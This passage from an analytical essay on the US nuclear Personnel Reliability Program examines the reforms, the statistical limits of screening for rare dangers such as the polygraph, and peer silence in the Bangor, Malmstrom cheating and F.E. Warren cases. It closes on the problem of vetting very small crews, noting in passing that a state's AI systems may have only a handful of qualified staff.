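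This evidence is limited because the reviewers relied on interviews and their own judgment, and did not count how many people had avoided care or faked stress. The people they interviewed also had an interest in lighter rules. Still, the reviewers heard much the same from Air Force units and from the Navy's guards and maintenance staff, and the incentives they described are easy to understand. Submarine crews had less to complain about, and the reviewers considered the Navy's approach to them more reasonable.

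The reviewers wanted units to suspend people only for an actual cause. After a medical appointment, members would tell a supervisor about anything relevant, and those who didn't would be subject to military discipline. The reviewers also recommended that inspectors stop auditing individual records. They proposed removing nuclear guards from the PRP because commanders already had to judge whether guards were fit to carry a weapon.

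### Did the reforms lower the bar?

The Defense Department adopted much of this advice. GAO reported in 2017 that the Joint Staff had reduced the requirements to nine essential elements, including a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a personal interview and continuous monitoring by peers and superiors. The department also abolished temporary decertification, which had taken effect as soon as officials received information that appeared to justify removal. A certifying official can now suspend someone while finding out what happened.

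The Air Force stopped reviewing the records of people who moved directly from one PRP post to another, because their units had already been monitoring them. It also set up a central office to check the files of people entering the program from other jobs. Commanders at their previous bases used to do this, often with little nuclear experience, and Air Force officials said they had applied the standards too strictly in some cases and too loosely in others. Giving the work to specialists should make decisions more consistent, though the commander of the person's new unit still makes the final judgment.

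The Air Force's 2024 manual continues in this direction. Its stated aim is to simplify the process so that certifying officials can decide more efficiently. In it, the Air Force also invites commanders to report any rule that interferes with the mission. The medical rules now concentrate on treatment that could affect reliability, which should exclude minor injuries such as a sprained ankle.

The Air Force's written standards for people still in the PRP have hardly changed, however, and some are stricter. Its manual forbids interim certification for controlled posts, and for critical posts it cuts the permitted age of a Top Secret investigation from ten years to five. The Defense Department's grounds for automatic removal still apply.

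The guards' case is harder to judge. When the Air Force moved them to its separate program in 2016, it reviewed 3,167 whom it had previously decertified or disqualified from the PRP and found 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, eligible again. Many of the original decisions may have been unnecessary, or the problems may have gone away, as when an injury heals. The rules had also changed, and some conditions no longer counted against anyone. But the Air Force was short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient. GAO does not report how many guards became eligible for each reason, so it is impossible to tell from the 83 percent whether the Air Force had been too strict before or was too lenient in 2016.

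Before introducing the new guard program everywhere, the Air Force tried it at six bases and concluded that it covered all nine elements. This trial tested whether the rules were complete, but it could not show whether commanders would make better decisions under them. When GAO reported in 2017, the Air Force had not yet reviewed how well the change was working.

The best evidence that the reforms improved commanders' judgment comes from one missile or bomber wing that had been inspected under the new procedures. Officials there told GAO that people felt more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. The program depends on such disclosures, so this would matter a great deal if it were true more widely. However, it is the opinion of a few officials at one wing, who had good reason to prefer gentler inspections. The reforms very probably reduced wasted time, but the evidence that they improved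 judgment is weak.

The greater risk of leniency may come from the changes to inspections. The services now inspect nuclear units every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors mostly observe, interview people and ask them to talk through hypothetical cases. In the Air Force, they look at individual records only if the answers show that someone doesn't know the procedures. The changes remove the incentive to suspend people for a dental appointment and end the practice of citing units for using the wrong color of ink on a form. They also make careless decisions harder to find. GAO's auditors found the unexplained drug cases of the early 1990s by reading files, and an official who describes the procedure perfectly can still certify someone unfit for nuclear duty.

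The Navy has kept a limited version of that check. Its inspectors review a sample of health records from people who recently entered or returned to the program, which lets them see how officials handled real cases without auditing everyone.

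## What screening can and cannot predict

Inspectors can check how a certifying official handled known facts about a crew member, but the official must also predict how that person will behave, including in a crisis neither of them has faced. These predictions are much harder to get right for rare dangers than for common problems, in large part because when few people pose a danger, even a fairly accurate screen can flag mostly people who don't.

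### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Three numbers determine how far to trust a test. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of sound people it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of the whole group who are dangerous before anyone takes the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

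Here s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate.

Suppose a state tests 10,000 candidates, 10 of whom would misuse a weapon. The test catches 8 of those 10 but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, or 999 people. Two dangerous candidates therefore pass, and a flagged candidate has only about a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous.

Even with half the false positive rate, the test would flag about 62 sound people for every dangerous one. The original test would do far better if 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous instead of 10, flagging about 12 sound people for each dangerous one. But the people running the test can't choose the base rate, and for the worst kinds of betrayal it is unknown.

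Even this test makes a crew safer. Among the 8,993 people who pass, about 1 in 4,500 is dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. For a crew of 12 picked at random, the chance that at least one member is dangerous falls from about 1.2 percent to about 0.27 percent. But the test also rejects 999 sound candidates, which a state can accept when thousands apply but not when few people can do the job.

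Giving flagged candidates a second test would reduce the number of sound people wrongly rejected. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 100 sound people would fail both. However, the number of dangerous people who got through would rise from 2 to between 3 and 4.

### Crews chosen through one patron

The 0.27 percent figure and the benefit of the two-person rule both depend on crew members being independent of each other. If they are, the chance that two or more of the 12 are dangerous is about 1 in 300,000.

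Now suppose that one patron fills all 12 places with followers who would do whatever he asked, and that he has the same 1 in 4,500 chance of wanting to misuse the weapons as anyone else who passed. The chance that the crew has at least one dangerous member falls to 1 in 4,500, or 0.02 percent. But if one member is dangerous, all 12 are, so the chance of having two or more rises almost seventyfold to the same figure, and the two-person rule no longer protects against misuse. The true figure could well be higher, because someone who fills a crew with followers may be planning to misuse the weapons. Testing each follower would probably not help, since they may have clean records and no plans of their own.

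Real cases also show people committing offenses in groups. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses. Someone else had recruited 40 percent of the 67 who began after 1989, and in 40 percent of those cases, or about one in six of the 67, the recruiter was a relative or friend. Abrams describes a drug ring in an Army nuclear missile battalion in which the dealers said that 125 others in the unit were users. Twenty-three members of the PRP were involved and kept their certification because officials lacked hard evidence against them.

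In *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, the economist Dumas (2001) argued that a delusional but charismatic commander could draw a sane crew into his view of the world if he controlled their sleep, food and contact with outsiders. Dumas thought a missile submarine, cut off for months, offered the right conditions, though he considered a full-blown case unlikely. His examples were religious groups such as the one at Jonestown, whose members had chosen to follow their leader. He recommended rotating crews and commanders, which would help restore some independence.

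### The polygraph as a test case

The polygraph is the screening method with the most thoroughly examined error rates. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for the US government and considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies.

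The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It considered this better than polygraphs could achieve in real screening. The table gives its results for the "suspicious" and "friendly" settings of the same test.

| | Suspicious setting | Friendly setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
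| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious setting, only about 1 in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the friendly setting, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do most of the spies. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the setting.

Agencies have experienced both kinds of error. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some were effectively suspended for years. The National Research Council was at least as worried about people who pass. It found that many security officials believed passing "cleared" a person, but under the friendly setting the chance that someone who passes is a spy is 0.08 percent, barely lower than the 0.1 percent before the test. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside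 the FBI, and the council's committee judged that three polygraph tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

In all 57 studies the committee used, examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening involves no such incident, so an examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and even an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy may also learn to control the responses the polygraph measures. The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

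Researchers have argued about the polygraph ever since. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the later studies in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* and found that their quality had changed little and that the committee's conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) were more favorable in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They combined 138 datasets and found that, in a group of typical studies, examiners who reached a decision were right 86 percent of the time. One of the three researchers worked for a lie-detection company. They acknowledged that field studies generally relied on confessions to establish who was guilty.

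This dispute is mainly about criminal investigations, and settling it would make little difference to screening for spies. If the polygraph were right about 86 percent of spies and 86 percent of loyal employees, testing a group of 10,000 that included 10 spies would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 1,400 other people. Honts and colleagues also calculated that a result indicating deception was statistically significantly more informative than an ordinary person's judgment only when at least 1 percent of the people tested were guilty. For results indicating honesty, the threshold was 5 percent. Spies make up 0.1 percent of the group in this example, well below both thresholds.

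Interviews detect lies less reliably without a polygraph. Honts and colleagues cite research putting ordinary people's accuracy at about 54 percent, little better than chance, and police officers do no better. A certifying official should therefore not expect to spot a liar in the admission interview.

### What officials can observe and what they must infer

A breath test measures alcohol at the time of the test, a credit report lists debts, and a physician can diagnose many illnesses. Officials can check these findings against other evidence, so they can learn how often a method is wrong and improve it. They can't check a prediction that someone will betray the country in six years, or will freeze when a real launch order arrives, in the same way. Very few people are ever in a situation that would test such a prediction, and when nothing happens, officials can't know whether it was right.

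Common problems are also easier to screen for because a larger share of the people flagged actually have them. In a survey that Abrams reported in 1991, 9 percent of US military personnel said they had used drugs in the past year. At that base rate, the imaginary test from earlier would be correct for 44 percent of the people it flagged for drug use, compared with 0.8 percent of those it flagged as dangerous.

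Screening can miss both drug use and some disorders. According to Dumas, in 2001 there was no affordable way to screen large numbers of urine samples for LSD. Abrams wrote that psychosis tends to appear gradually and rarely leads to a security breach, while character and behavior disorders, which are more common, may not become apparent until after a breach.

A credit check would be of little help in identifying most of the offenders in Herbig's most recent group. Debt is the usual example of an observable warning sign, since an indebted officer could sell secrets, but money was a motive for only 28 percent of these offenders, down from 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 68 percent received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 percent, and don't appear in financial records.

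Personality is no better as a guide. In *Why Spy Now?*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Wilder (2017) argued that a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity together lead people to spy. Psychologists repeatedly find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity in spies, but Wilder noted that many people, perhaps most, have some of these features and never do anything wrong. Rejecting everyone with slight narcissism would produce a very high false positive rate. Screeners may also miss the crisis, because it can be a silent rage over an old slight.

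### People who change after they enter

Screening at hiring cannot detect some causes of a harmful act because they do not exist yet. In a study of people who had attacked their employers' computer systems, discussed in Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005), a bad experience at work had triggered the insider's actions in 62 percent of cases. Schneier cautions that researchers can study only the attacks that someone noticed, and revenge is easier to notice than quiet theft.

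Christy and Rasmussen reported in 1963 that the Navy's most dangerous situations involved people who had seemed well when first assigned. This is weaker evidence that people change than it looks. If the Navy turns away everyone who is visibly disturbed, nearly all later incidents must involve people who seemed well, however good or bad the screening is. The finding also does not distinguish sailors who became ill later from those who were already ill and hid it.

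A study of submariners suggests that the work itself does harm. According to Abrams, from 1968 to 1973 submariners had twice the rate of neuropsychiatric illness of surface sailors who had gone through the same health screening. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since this was not an experiment, but a difference in entry screening can't explain the gap. In another study, military men who spent 105 days in isolation became more bored, irritable, depressed and hostile.

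Screening can also miss the effects of earlier trauma, and an examiner could pass an affected person in good faith. Dumas noted that disorders caused by trauma may begin days, months or years after the event, so someone who seems fully recovered may cope badly with some later, unrelated stress.

In some cases, there seems to have been nothing for screening to find. Tommy Metcalf, a fire-control technician on a Trident submarine based at Bangor, suffocated an elderly couple in their home in July 1989. The Navy reportedly reviewed his records afterward and found no problem with the way it had screened him.

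### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of screening reply that it can discourage bad applicants, prompt people to admit misconduct and remove those with ordinary impairments, and that finding traitors was never its main purpose. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster reasoned similarly in 2002 when it recommended more polygraph screening at the bureau without taking a position on whether the test detects lies. A later directive by James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, continued polygraph screening despite scientists' doubts, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

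A Defense Department study, described by the Federation of American Scientists, counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct during polygraph tests in 2010 and 2011. The department said that most of this information would not have come out otherwise. The admissions ranged from minor security lapses to serious felonies, so the total does not show how much the tests reduced danger. It also omits people who concealed their misconduct, as a disciplined spy would.

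Deterrence is hard to measure. The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraph screening deters some people, but found little scientific evidence of this. The effect depends on people believing that the test works. Fear of a false result may also keep good candidates from applying.

The defenders' best evidence comes from drug testing. Early surveys found similar rates of drug use among military personnel and civilians. The armed forces adopted drug testing and zero tolerance in 1981. By 1985, according to Abrams, service members aged 18 to 25 were less than half as likely as civilians of the same age to have used drugs in the previous 30 days. The share of all personnel reporting harmful effects from drug use fell from at least 13 percent in 1980 to under 4 percent in 1988.

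The success of drug screening probably doesn't carry over to screening for betrayal. Drug use was common, a laboratory could confirm it, and the services could test the same person repeatedly. A commander who removes drug users from a crew makes accidents and poor judgment less likely, but learns almost nothing about whether any remaining member would sell a code. For that danger, the National Research Council favored measures that make spying harder to carry out and easier to detect, regardless of who holds the job.

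## When colleagues stay silent or conceal

A certifying official may see a launch officer at briefings and interviews, but the officer who shares her underground shifts and the friends she drinks with see much more of her. Screening cannot predict most of what may go wrong after she enters the PRP, so her continuing evaluation depends heavily on whether these people report what they notice. The rules now require them to, but in several well-documented cases nobody did. In the largest case, most of the people who knew had taken part themselves.

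### Warning signs at Bangor

On the evening of January 14, 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in the head while on guard in a tower at Bangor's weapons facility. He was PRP-certified and cleared to know where the weapons were. Abrams reports that Jelly had behaved strangely for several weeks. He had spoken of suicide, pushed a needle and thread through the skin of his arms, and told people that in an earlier life he had been a soldier who died in Vietnam. Abrams writes that Jelly would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this.

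A year later, Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates in their living quarters. He then went to a pawn shop for another pistol, killed the clerk, critically wounded her brother, and killed himself in a motel. He too was PRP-certified. Other sailors knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. According to GAO, he had also said he had no problem killing anyone. None of this reached the officials who ran the PRP.

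The Navy concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed in Drizpaul's case. It was also seriously concerned that servicemen were reluctant to inform on each other, and recommended training them on which behavior they had to report.

Reluctance to inform may not be the whole explanation. Jelly's fellow servicemen told investigators that they had not reported his talk of suicide and reincarnation because he was always "joking around", so they may have misread him. Nobody counted how many other young Marines made morbid jokes and never harmed anyone. If there were many, a rule to report every such joke would produce mostly false alarms. A colleague can report some of the other signs, such as an unregistered gun or a needle through the skin, without guessing what the person is thinking.

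Peer reporting also cannot help if colleagues notice nothing. Two other men connected with Bangor killed people in the summer of 1989. One was Tommy Metcalf, the technician whose records the Navy found to be in order, and the other was William Pawlyk, a former commander of a submarine group there. Abrams mentions no warning signs that their colleagues had seen.

The silence at Bangor was not unusual. The Pentagon's assistant for nuclear matters told GAO's auditors that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a potential problem. The PRP directive then in force did not require such reports. The Defense Department was adding the requirement when GAO wrote in 1992, along with a warning that staying silent might cast doubt on a person's own reliability.

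### Two years of shared answers at Malmstrom

About twenty years later, launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which operates 150 nuclear missiles, were sharing the answers to their proficiency tests. These officers needed PRP certification to do their jobs. Every month they took three tests of about 30 questions each, with a passing score of 90 percent. The subjects included "emergency war orders", the messages that govern targeting and launch.

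Investigators called the four junior officers at the center of the network "the librarians" (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). They texted answers to other officers, sometimes as photographs, one of which showed a classified answer. The Air Force first thought the cheating took place in August and September 2013, but investigators who examined the officers' phones found signs of it from November 2011 to November 2013.

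The PRP did not uncover any of this. According to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, Air Force criminal investigators were looking into drug use by two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Messages on those officers' phones led the investigators to 11 others at six more bases, including Malmstrom. When they searched Malmstrom launch officers' phones for evidence about drugs, they found test answers.

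According to Garamone in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, the Air Force had learned by mid-January 2014 that one officer had sent answers to 16 others. Officials had then approached every launch officer on the base, and 17 more had admitted that they at least knew about the sharing. None of them had told a commander.

The count then grew as investigators went through the phones. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), held on March 27, gave several totals that are easy to confuse. Some come from a Commander Directed Investigation, an internal inquiry led by a general from another command. That investigation finished in February, while other work continued.

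| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Officers implicated in the first announcement, in mid-January |
| 92 | Officers under investigation later in January |
| 98 | Cases known when the internal inquiry did its work |
| 88 | Cases the inquiry reviewed; criminal investigators kept the other 10 |
| 79 | Reviewed cases in which the evidence supported the allegation |
| 9 | Reviewed cases in which it did not |
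| 100 | Officers implicated by March 27 |
| 82 | Officers facing discipline from their commanders by then |

The last figure excludes the nine officers the inquiry had cleared and another nine whose cases were still with criminal investigators. Eight of those nine cases involved classified information.

Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. The 79 substantiated cases therefore amounted to about 42 percent of the base's launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks them down by what each officer did:

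- 28 both sent and received answers;
- 4 only sent them;
- 9 asked for answers and got them;
- 30 received answers;
- 3 asked for answers but did not get any;
- 5 knew about the cheating and did not report it.

So 74 of the 79 had sent, received or asked for answers, and only five were pure bystanders. There may well have been more bystanders, since a text message leaves evidence on a phone and an overheard conversation does not.

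The Air Force removed nine officers, including the commanders of all three missile squadrons, and the wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force held them responsible for failing to supervise their crews.

It is less clear whether the removed commanders knew about the cheating. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said they did not. But when investigators surveyed missile officers, 60.2 percent agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior. One officer called those leaders "just another generation of cheaters". The survey measured opinion, and officers under suspicion had reason to spread the blame. Still, an officer who believed that his commander already knew about the cheating would have seen little point in reporting it.

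### Why a passing score was not enough

None of the officers needed the answers to pass. They wanted 100 percent because, according to Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James, commanders in some cases decided promotions by test scores alone. Lieutenant Colonel Fujii-Takamoto's thesis, *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (2016), which draws on the internal inquiry, explains that wrong answers on tests were one of the few visible differences between officers. When a shift in a launch center goes well, nothing happens, so a supervisor has almost no evidence that one officer is better than another.

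Promotion also got launch officers out of a tedious job. They normally worked eight shifts a month underground, and those who became instructors worked two, according to the Department of Defense's 2014 outside review.

Getting perfect scores honestly month after month is very hard. An officer who knows the answers to 98 percent of the questions would almost never fall below 90 percent on a 30-question test, but she would get every question right only about 55 percent of the time. With three tests a month, she would have a perfect month about one time in six. If some of her colleagues have the answers in advance, she will usually look worse than they do, which gives her a strong reason to cheat too.

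Wilson blamed much of the cheating on the four officers at the center and said it probably would never have happened without them. He said three of them were also involved in illegal drug activity, though Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the inquiry connects only one of the four with drugs and three with sharing classified material. The four officers' use of phones probably did make the cheating spread faster and more widely, but the inquiry also found that instructors at the training base in California had led some students to expect help on tests once they reached their units.

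Sailors at a Navy nuclear propulsion training site in Charleston also cheated on an exam, and the 2014 reviewers found that the two cases had a lot in common. Sailors needed the Charleston qualification to become chief petty officers, and some had moved their families and bought homes there to earn it. In both services, an exam meant to measure whether people could do a task had come to decide their careers. This makes it unlikely that the trouble at Malmstrom came only from four dishonest officers.

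### Drugs and a shooting at F.E. Warren

F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, another missile base, had a drug ring in 2015 and 2016. Most of its members belonged to two security units that protected the nuclear weapons and the missile complex. They used LSD both on and off the base, and some also took cocaine and ecstasy. The Associated Press' *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD* reports, largely from court-martial transcripts, that the Air Force disciplined 14 airmen. Courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD and acquitted two other airmen.

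The airmen knew that social media could expose their drug use. At a gathering in late 2015, the man described as their leader, Nickolos Harris, set out rules for taking LSD, and the first was "No social media at all." In March 2016, one member posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which led investigators to the others.

A urine test might have exposed them earlier, but the Pentagon had stopped routinely testing for LSD in December 2006. In the previous three years, laboratories had found only four positive samples among 2.1 million. Dropping the test was a reasonable way to save money, but afterward almost no one except colleagues could detect LSD use, and many of the colleagues who knew about it were taking the drug themselves.

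The second case at the base began on July 20, 2025, when Airman Brayden Lovan died of a gunshot wound from a handgun that the Air Force had issued to another airman, Marcus White-Allen. Two airmen who were present, Sarbjot Badesha and Matthew Rodriguez, did not tell investigators what they had seen. In October they pleaded guilty to making false official statements, according to the 90th Missile Wing's *Court Martial Summary*. They admitted that White-Allen had jokingly pointed the gun at Lovan's chest before it went off.

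White-Allen had told Badesha to say the gun went off when he slammed his duty belt on a desk, and Rodriguez to say that his "holster went off". Investigators at first believed the gun had discharged by accident, but laboratory tests later found no defect in it. White-Allen was found dead in his dormitory room on October 8, before any trial. Badesha received 30 days' confinement and Rodriguez received 10.

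It is unclear whether the people in these two cases were PRP-certified. The Associated Press does not say that anyone in the drug ring was, and belonging to a security unit does not show that they were, because the Air Force moved its guards from the PRP to Arming and Use of Force in 2016. The 90th Missile Wing did not give the PRP status of White-Allen or the witnesses. If they were guards, the newer program would normally have covered them. Both cases are therefore better evidence of how airmen at a missile base protect each other than of how well the PRP works. At Bangor and Malmstrom, by contrast, the people whose conduct went unreported were in the program.

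### How silence becomes collective

James said that if even one person at Malmstrom had spoken up, things could have been very different. With so many people involved, it is surprising that nobody did. If each of the 79 officers had a 5 percent chance of reporting the cheating over the two years, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 98 percent. Complete silence would be at least as likely as not only if each officer's chance of reporting were below 1 percent.

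This calculation is too simple, since some officers joined late or cheated only once. But it shows how unlikely a long silence is if people decide independently. If all 79 instead respond to the same pressures and act alike, the chance of a report stays at 5 percent no matter how many of them know.

The officers at Malmstrom had several reasons to stay silent, and the first was shared guilt. Once a new lieutenant accepts help from an older crewmate on a test, neither can report the other without confessing. Each further exchange of answers puts another person in that position, and by the end at least 74 of the 79 officers were in it. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted by the Associated Press, thought they had probably adopted standards they found when they arrived.

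Career penalties made the problem worse. Launch officers believed that any error could reach senior leaders and end a career, so someone who reported a friend would expect to do him serious harm. The PRP's own penalty for silence may also have discouraged late reports. It gives people a good reason to report a problem on the day they discover it, but after a month of silence, reporting it also reveals that they broke the rule, and the delay becomes harder to explain as it grows.

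Launch officers also depended on each other every day. They worked in crews but took their tests alone, and some came to see sharing answers as another kind of teamwork. The inquiry noted a conflict between two Air Force teachings, "integrity first" and never leaving a wingman behind. The missile squadrons had few mid-ranking officers with whom a lieutenant could have raised a doubt. Fujii-Takamoto reports that crew members expressed loyalty to each other but not to their leaders or the organization.

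The witnesses to the 2025 shooting lied even though they had not fired the gun and one of their colleagues was dead. One person supplied both false accounts. Investigators usually give more weight to two witnesses who agree, but agreement means little if both are repeating what a third person told them to say.

All this weakens the two-person rule, though it is hard to know by how much. The rule assumes that the second person will refuse to join in a harmful act and will report it. People who conceal a friend's cheating or drug use might still refuse and report him if he tried to steal a launch code, because the danger would be obvious and they would have no guilt of their own to hide. None of these cases involved an attempt to misuse a weapon, so they can't show how the crews would have responded to one.

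### Were the weapons ever at risk?

Wilson insisted that the cheating had never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk. He argued that the missile force is built around redundant equipment, standard procedures and teamwork, so it does not depend on perfect individuals. The Air Force ordered every launch officer to take a new test in January 2014. Of the first 100 to finish, 97 passed, which matched the historical average.

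The retest is good evidence that most launch officers knew their jobs. It is less useful for judging the officers at Malmstrom who had cheated, because the published result covers a fifth of the whole force and is not broken down by base. The historical average may also include scores from tests on which officers had cheated. Wilson also said that 99.5 percent of the 25,000 people in his command did their work with excellence. That percentage includes everyone from mechanics to bomber crews, so it makes the problem look much smaller than it was among the launch officers at one base.

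Someone had sent one photograph of a classified answer over ordinary phones. Wilson said this did no harm but declined to give details for security reasons, so outsiders can't check his claim.

An Air Force spokesman gave a similar reply about the drug ring, saying that the airmen had used drugs off duty and that "multiple checks" ensured nobody reported for duty under the influence. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of using drugs on duty. But one airman, Kyle Morrison, acknowledged at his court-martial that while on LSD he could not have responded if the base had recalled him for a nuclear security emergency.

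Even if Wilson and the spokesman were right about the weapons, they did not address what the silence meant for vetting. Commanders certified these people partly on the assumption that colleagues would report any serious problem. At Malmstrom this assumption was false for two years, so commanders could infer very little about anyone's reliability from the absence of reports.

### Inspecting and asking

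Outside inspection can miss misconduct that colleagues conceal. Inspectors were examining the missile force throughout the cheating. In April 2013, a Pentagon advisory group led by General Larry Welch, who later co-led the 2014 outside review, described the nuclear force as "professional, disciplined, committed and attentive". *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014) reports that the Air Force's chief of staff took this to mean there was no larger hidden problem. His spokeswoman later said that Welch's study had mainly concerned organization. That is a fair defense, but it also means that a favorable review of an organization can reveal little about its members' conduct.

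That August, Malmstrom failed an inspection of the safety, security and control of its weapons, and the Air Force sent in an officer to improve the base's security force. The cheating went on until November. The Pentagon's second-ranking official visited F.E. Warren a month before the drug investigation there became public. He watched airmen from the alleged ringleader's squadron demonstrate how they would recapture a missile silo.

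Tighter inspections may even have encouraged the cheating. Lowther, who had served on the inquiry team, wrote in *A year later* (2015) that many current and former officers blamed the cheating on the tighter inspections that followed earlier nuclear mistakes. Overworked leaders had responded by demanding more of their crews. The officers' explanation partly excuses them, but it fits what the 2014 reviewers heard about inspections taking priority over the mission.

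Asking people directly takes less effort, and the Air Force relied on it to find out whether officers at the other two missile bases had cheated. It asked every launch officer to disclose any knowledge of shared test material, as the PRP required. Nobody at the other bases reported any. Investigators also held group discussions there, but they did not search phones as they had at Malmstrom, because no evidence led them to the other bases. Reporters were skeptical, and one told Northern Public Radio (2014) that officials had essentially asked whether anyone was cheating, heard no, and stopped there.

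Malmstrom shows how unreliable denials can be. The first round of questions there produced only 17 admissions, even though officers knew that investigators already had phones with answers on them. The number implicated later rose by 66. At bases where investigators had no such evidence, a guilty officer would have had even less reason to confess. Malmstrom may really have been worse than other bases, since its officers reported less confidence in the integrity of their tests. But investigators asked them after the scandal had broken, which may have influenced their answers.

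Text messages, a video and a laboratory examination of a gun exposed what colleagues had not reported in these cases. None of this evidence depended on a colleague's willingness to report, but investigators found the messages and the video partly by luck. A state could look for such evidence more systematically, for example by comparing test answers for suspicious patterns or by setting unannounced tests with new questions. Either method could have exposed the cheating at Malmstrom without anyone informing on a friend.

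### Making it safer to speak

Another approach is to reduce the negative consequences of reporting. After the scandal, the Air Force campaigned to promote its core values and told people they had a duty to act when they saw something wrong. Launch officers already had that duty under the PRP, so repeating it was unlikely to change much by itself.

The Air Force also asked junior officers and enlisted airmen to interview their peers about problems in the missile force. They spoke to 835 people and collected nearly 2,000 survey responses. The program covered working conditions and morale rather than misconduct, but people spoke openly about their leaders. Describing a unit's problems is easier than accusing a friend by name. Commanders could use regular surveys like these to find units that need a closer look, if respondents trusted them not to trace the answers.

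A confidential channel for reporting individuals would be harder to protect, because in a crew of two the accused person can usually guess who made the report. None of these cases tested such a channel. It would probably have done little for the Malmstrom officers who had themselves cheated, because an investigation would have reached them too.

The most convincing reform removed the reason for cheating. The Air Force first made the monthly tests pass or fail and stopped recording scores. It then replaced the tests with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification for duty. Officers no longer needed perfect scores, so they had no use for stolen answers, and they had less reason to hide their mistakes.

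Lowther returned to the three missile bases after a year and interviewed more than 50 people. He found the Air Force carrying out nearly all the recommendations from the peer interviews and saw real reason to believe the culture was changing. His account is encouraging, but he had helped investigate the original problem and was writing early in the reforms. The drug ring at F.E. Warren formed at about the same time, but most of its members were guards, so it provides little evidence about whether the testing reforms worked.

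A commander can forgive a launch officer who admits misreading a procedure in a simulator, but can't promise to overlook serious misconduct such as drug dealing or a killing. The commander can still treat the first person to come forward much better than those who wait. Each member of a group then has to worry that someone else will go first, so the group is less likely to stay silent. Neither Wilson nor Lowther mentions any lighter treatment for the 17 officers at Malmstrom who admitted what they knew in January 2014. By February 2015, 16 officers had lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the others had received milder administrative penalties.

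At F.E. Warren, Morrison confessed when investigators questioned him, became an informant and helped them gather evidence against ten other airmen. Prosecutors agreed to spare him a punitive discharge in return for his testimony, though he served five months in confinement. He cooperated only after the Snapchat video had led investigators to the ring.

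## Vetting when few people can do the job

The Air Force could take about 100 launch officers off duty at Malmstrom because it had others to replace them. The Department of Defense tells units to fill a vacant PRP post with a certified person "as rapidly as possible", which works only if a suitable person exists. If only a handful of people know how to do a job, as may happen with a state's AI systems, removing one can leave a post empty for months or years, and everyone involved in the vetting knows this, including the person under review.

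### The arithmetic of a small crew

From 1975 to 1990, an average of 4 percent of people in the PRP lost certification each year. At that rate, a ten-person crew has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.96^10) of losing at least one member in a year, if removals are independent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 10 percent of sound people, a single round has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of flagging at least one member of a crew of ten sound people.

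| Crew size | Chance of losing someone in a year | Chance of wrongly flagging someone in one round | Share of the crew lost with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 56% | 88% | 5% |
| 50 | 87% | 99% | 2% |

Larger crews lose people more often, but each loss matters less. A force of 1,000 would lose about 40 people a year, and rarely fewer than 28 or more than 52, so it could train replacements in advance. At the same rate, a crew of ten would lose nobody in most years, but a single loss would remove a tenth of its strength. If a replacement needs two years of training, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will leave before the replacement is ready.

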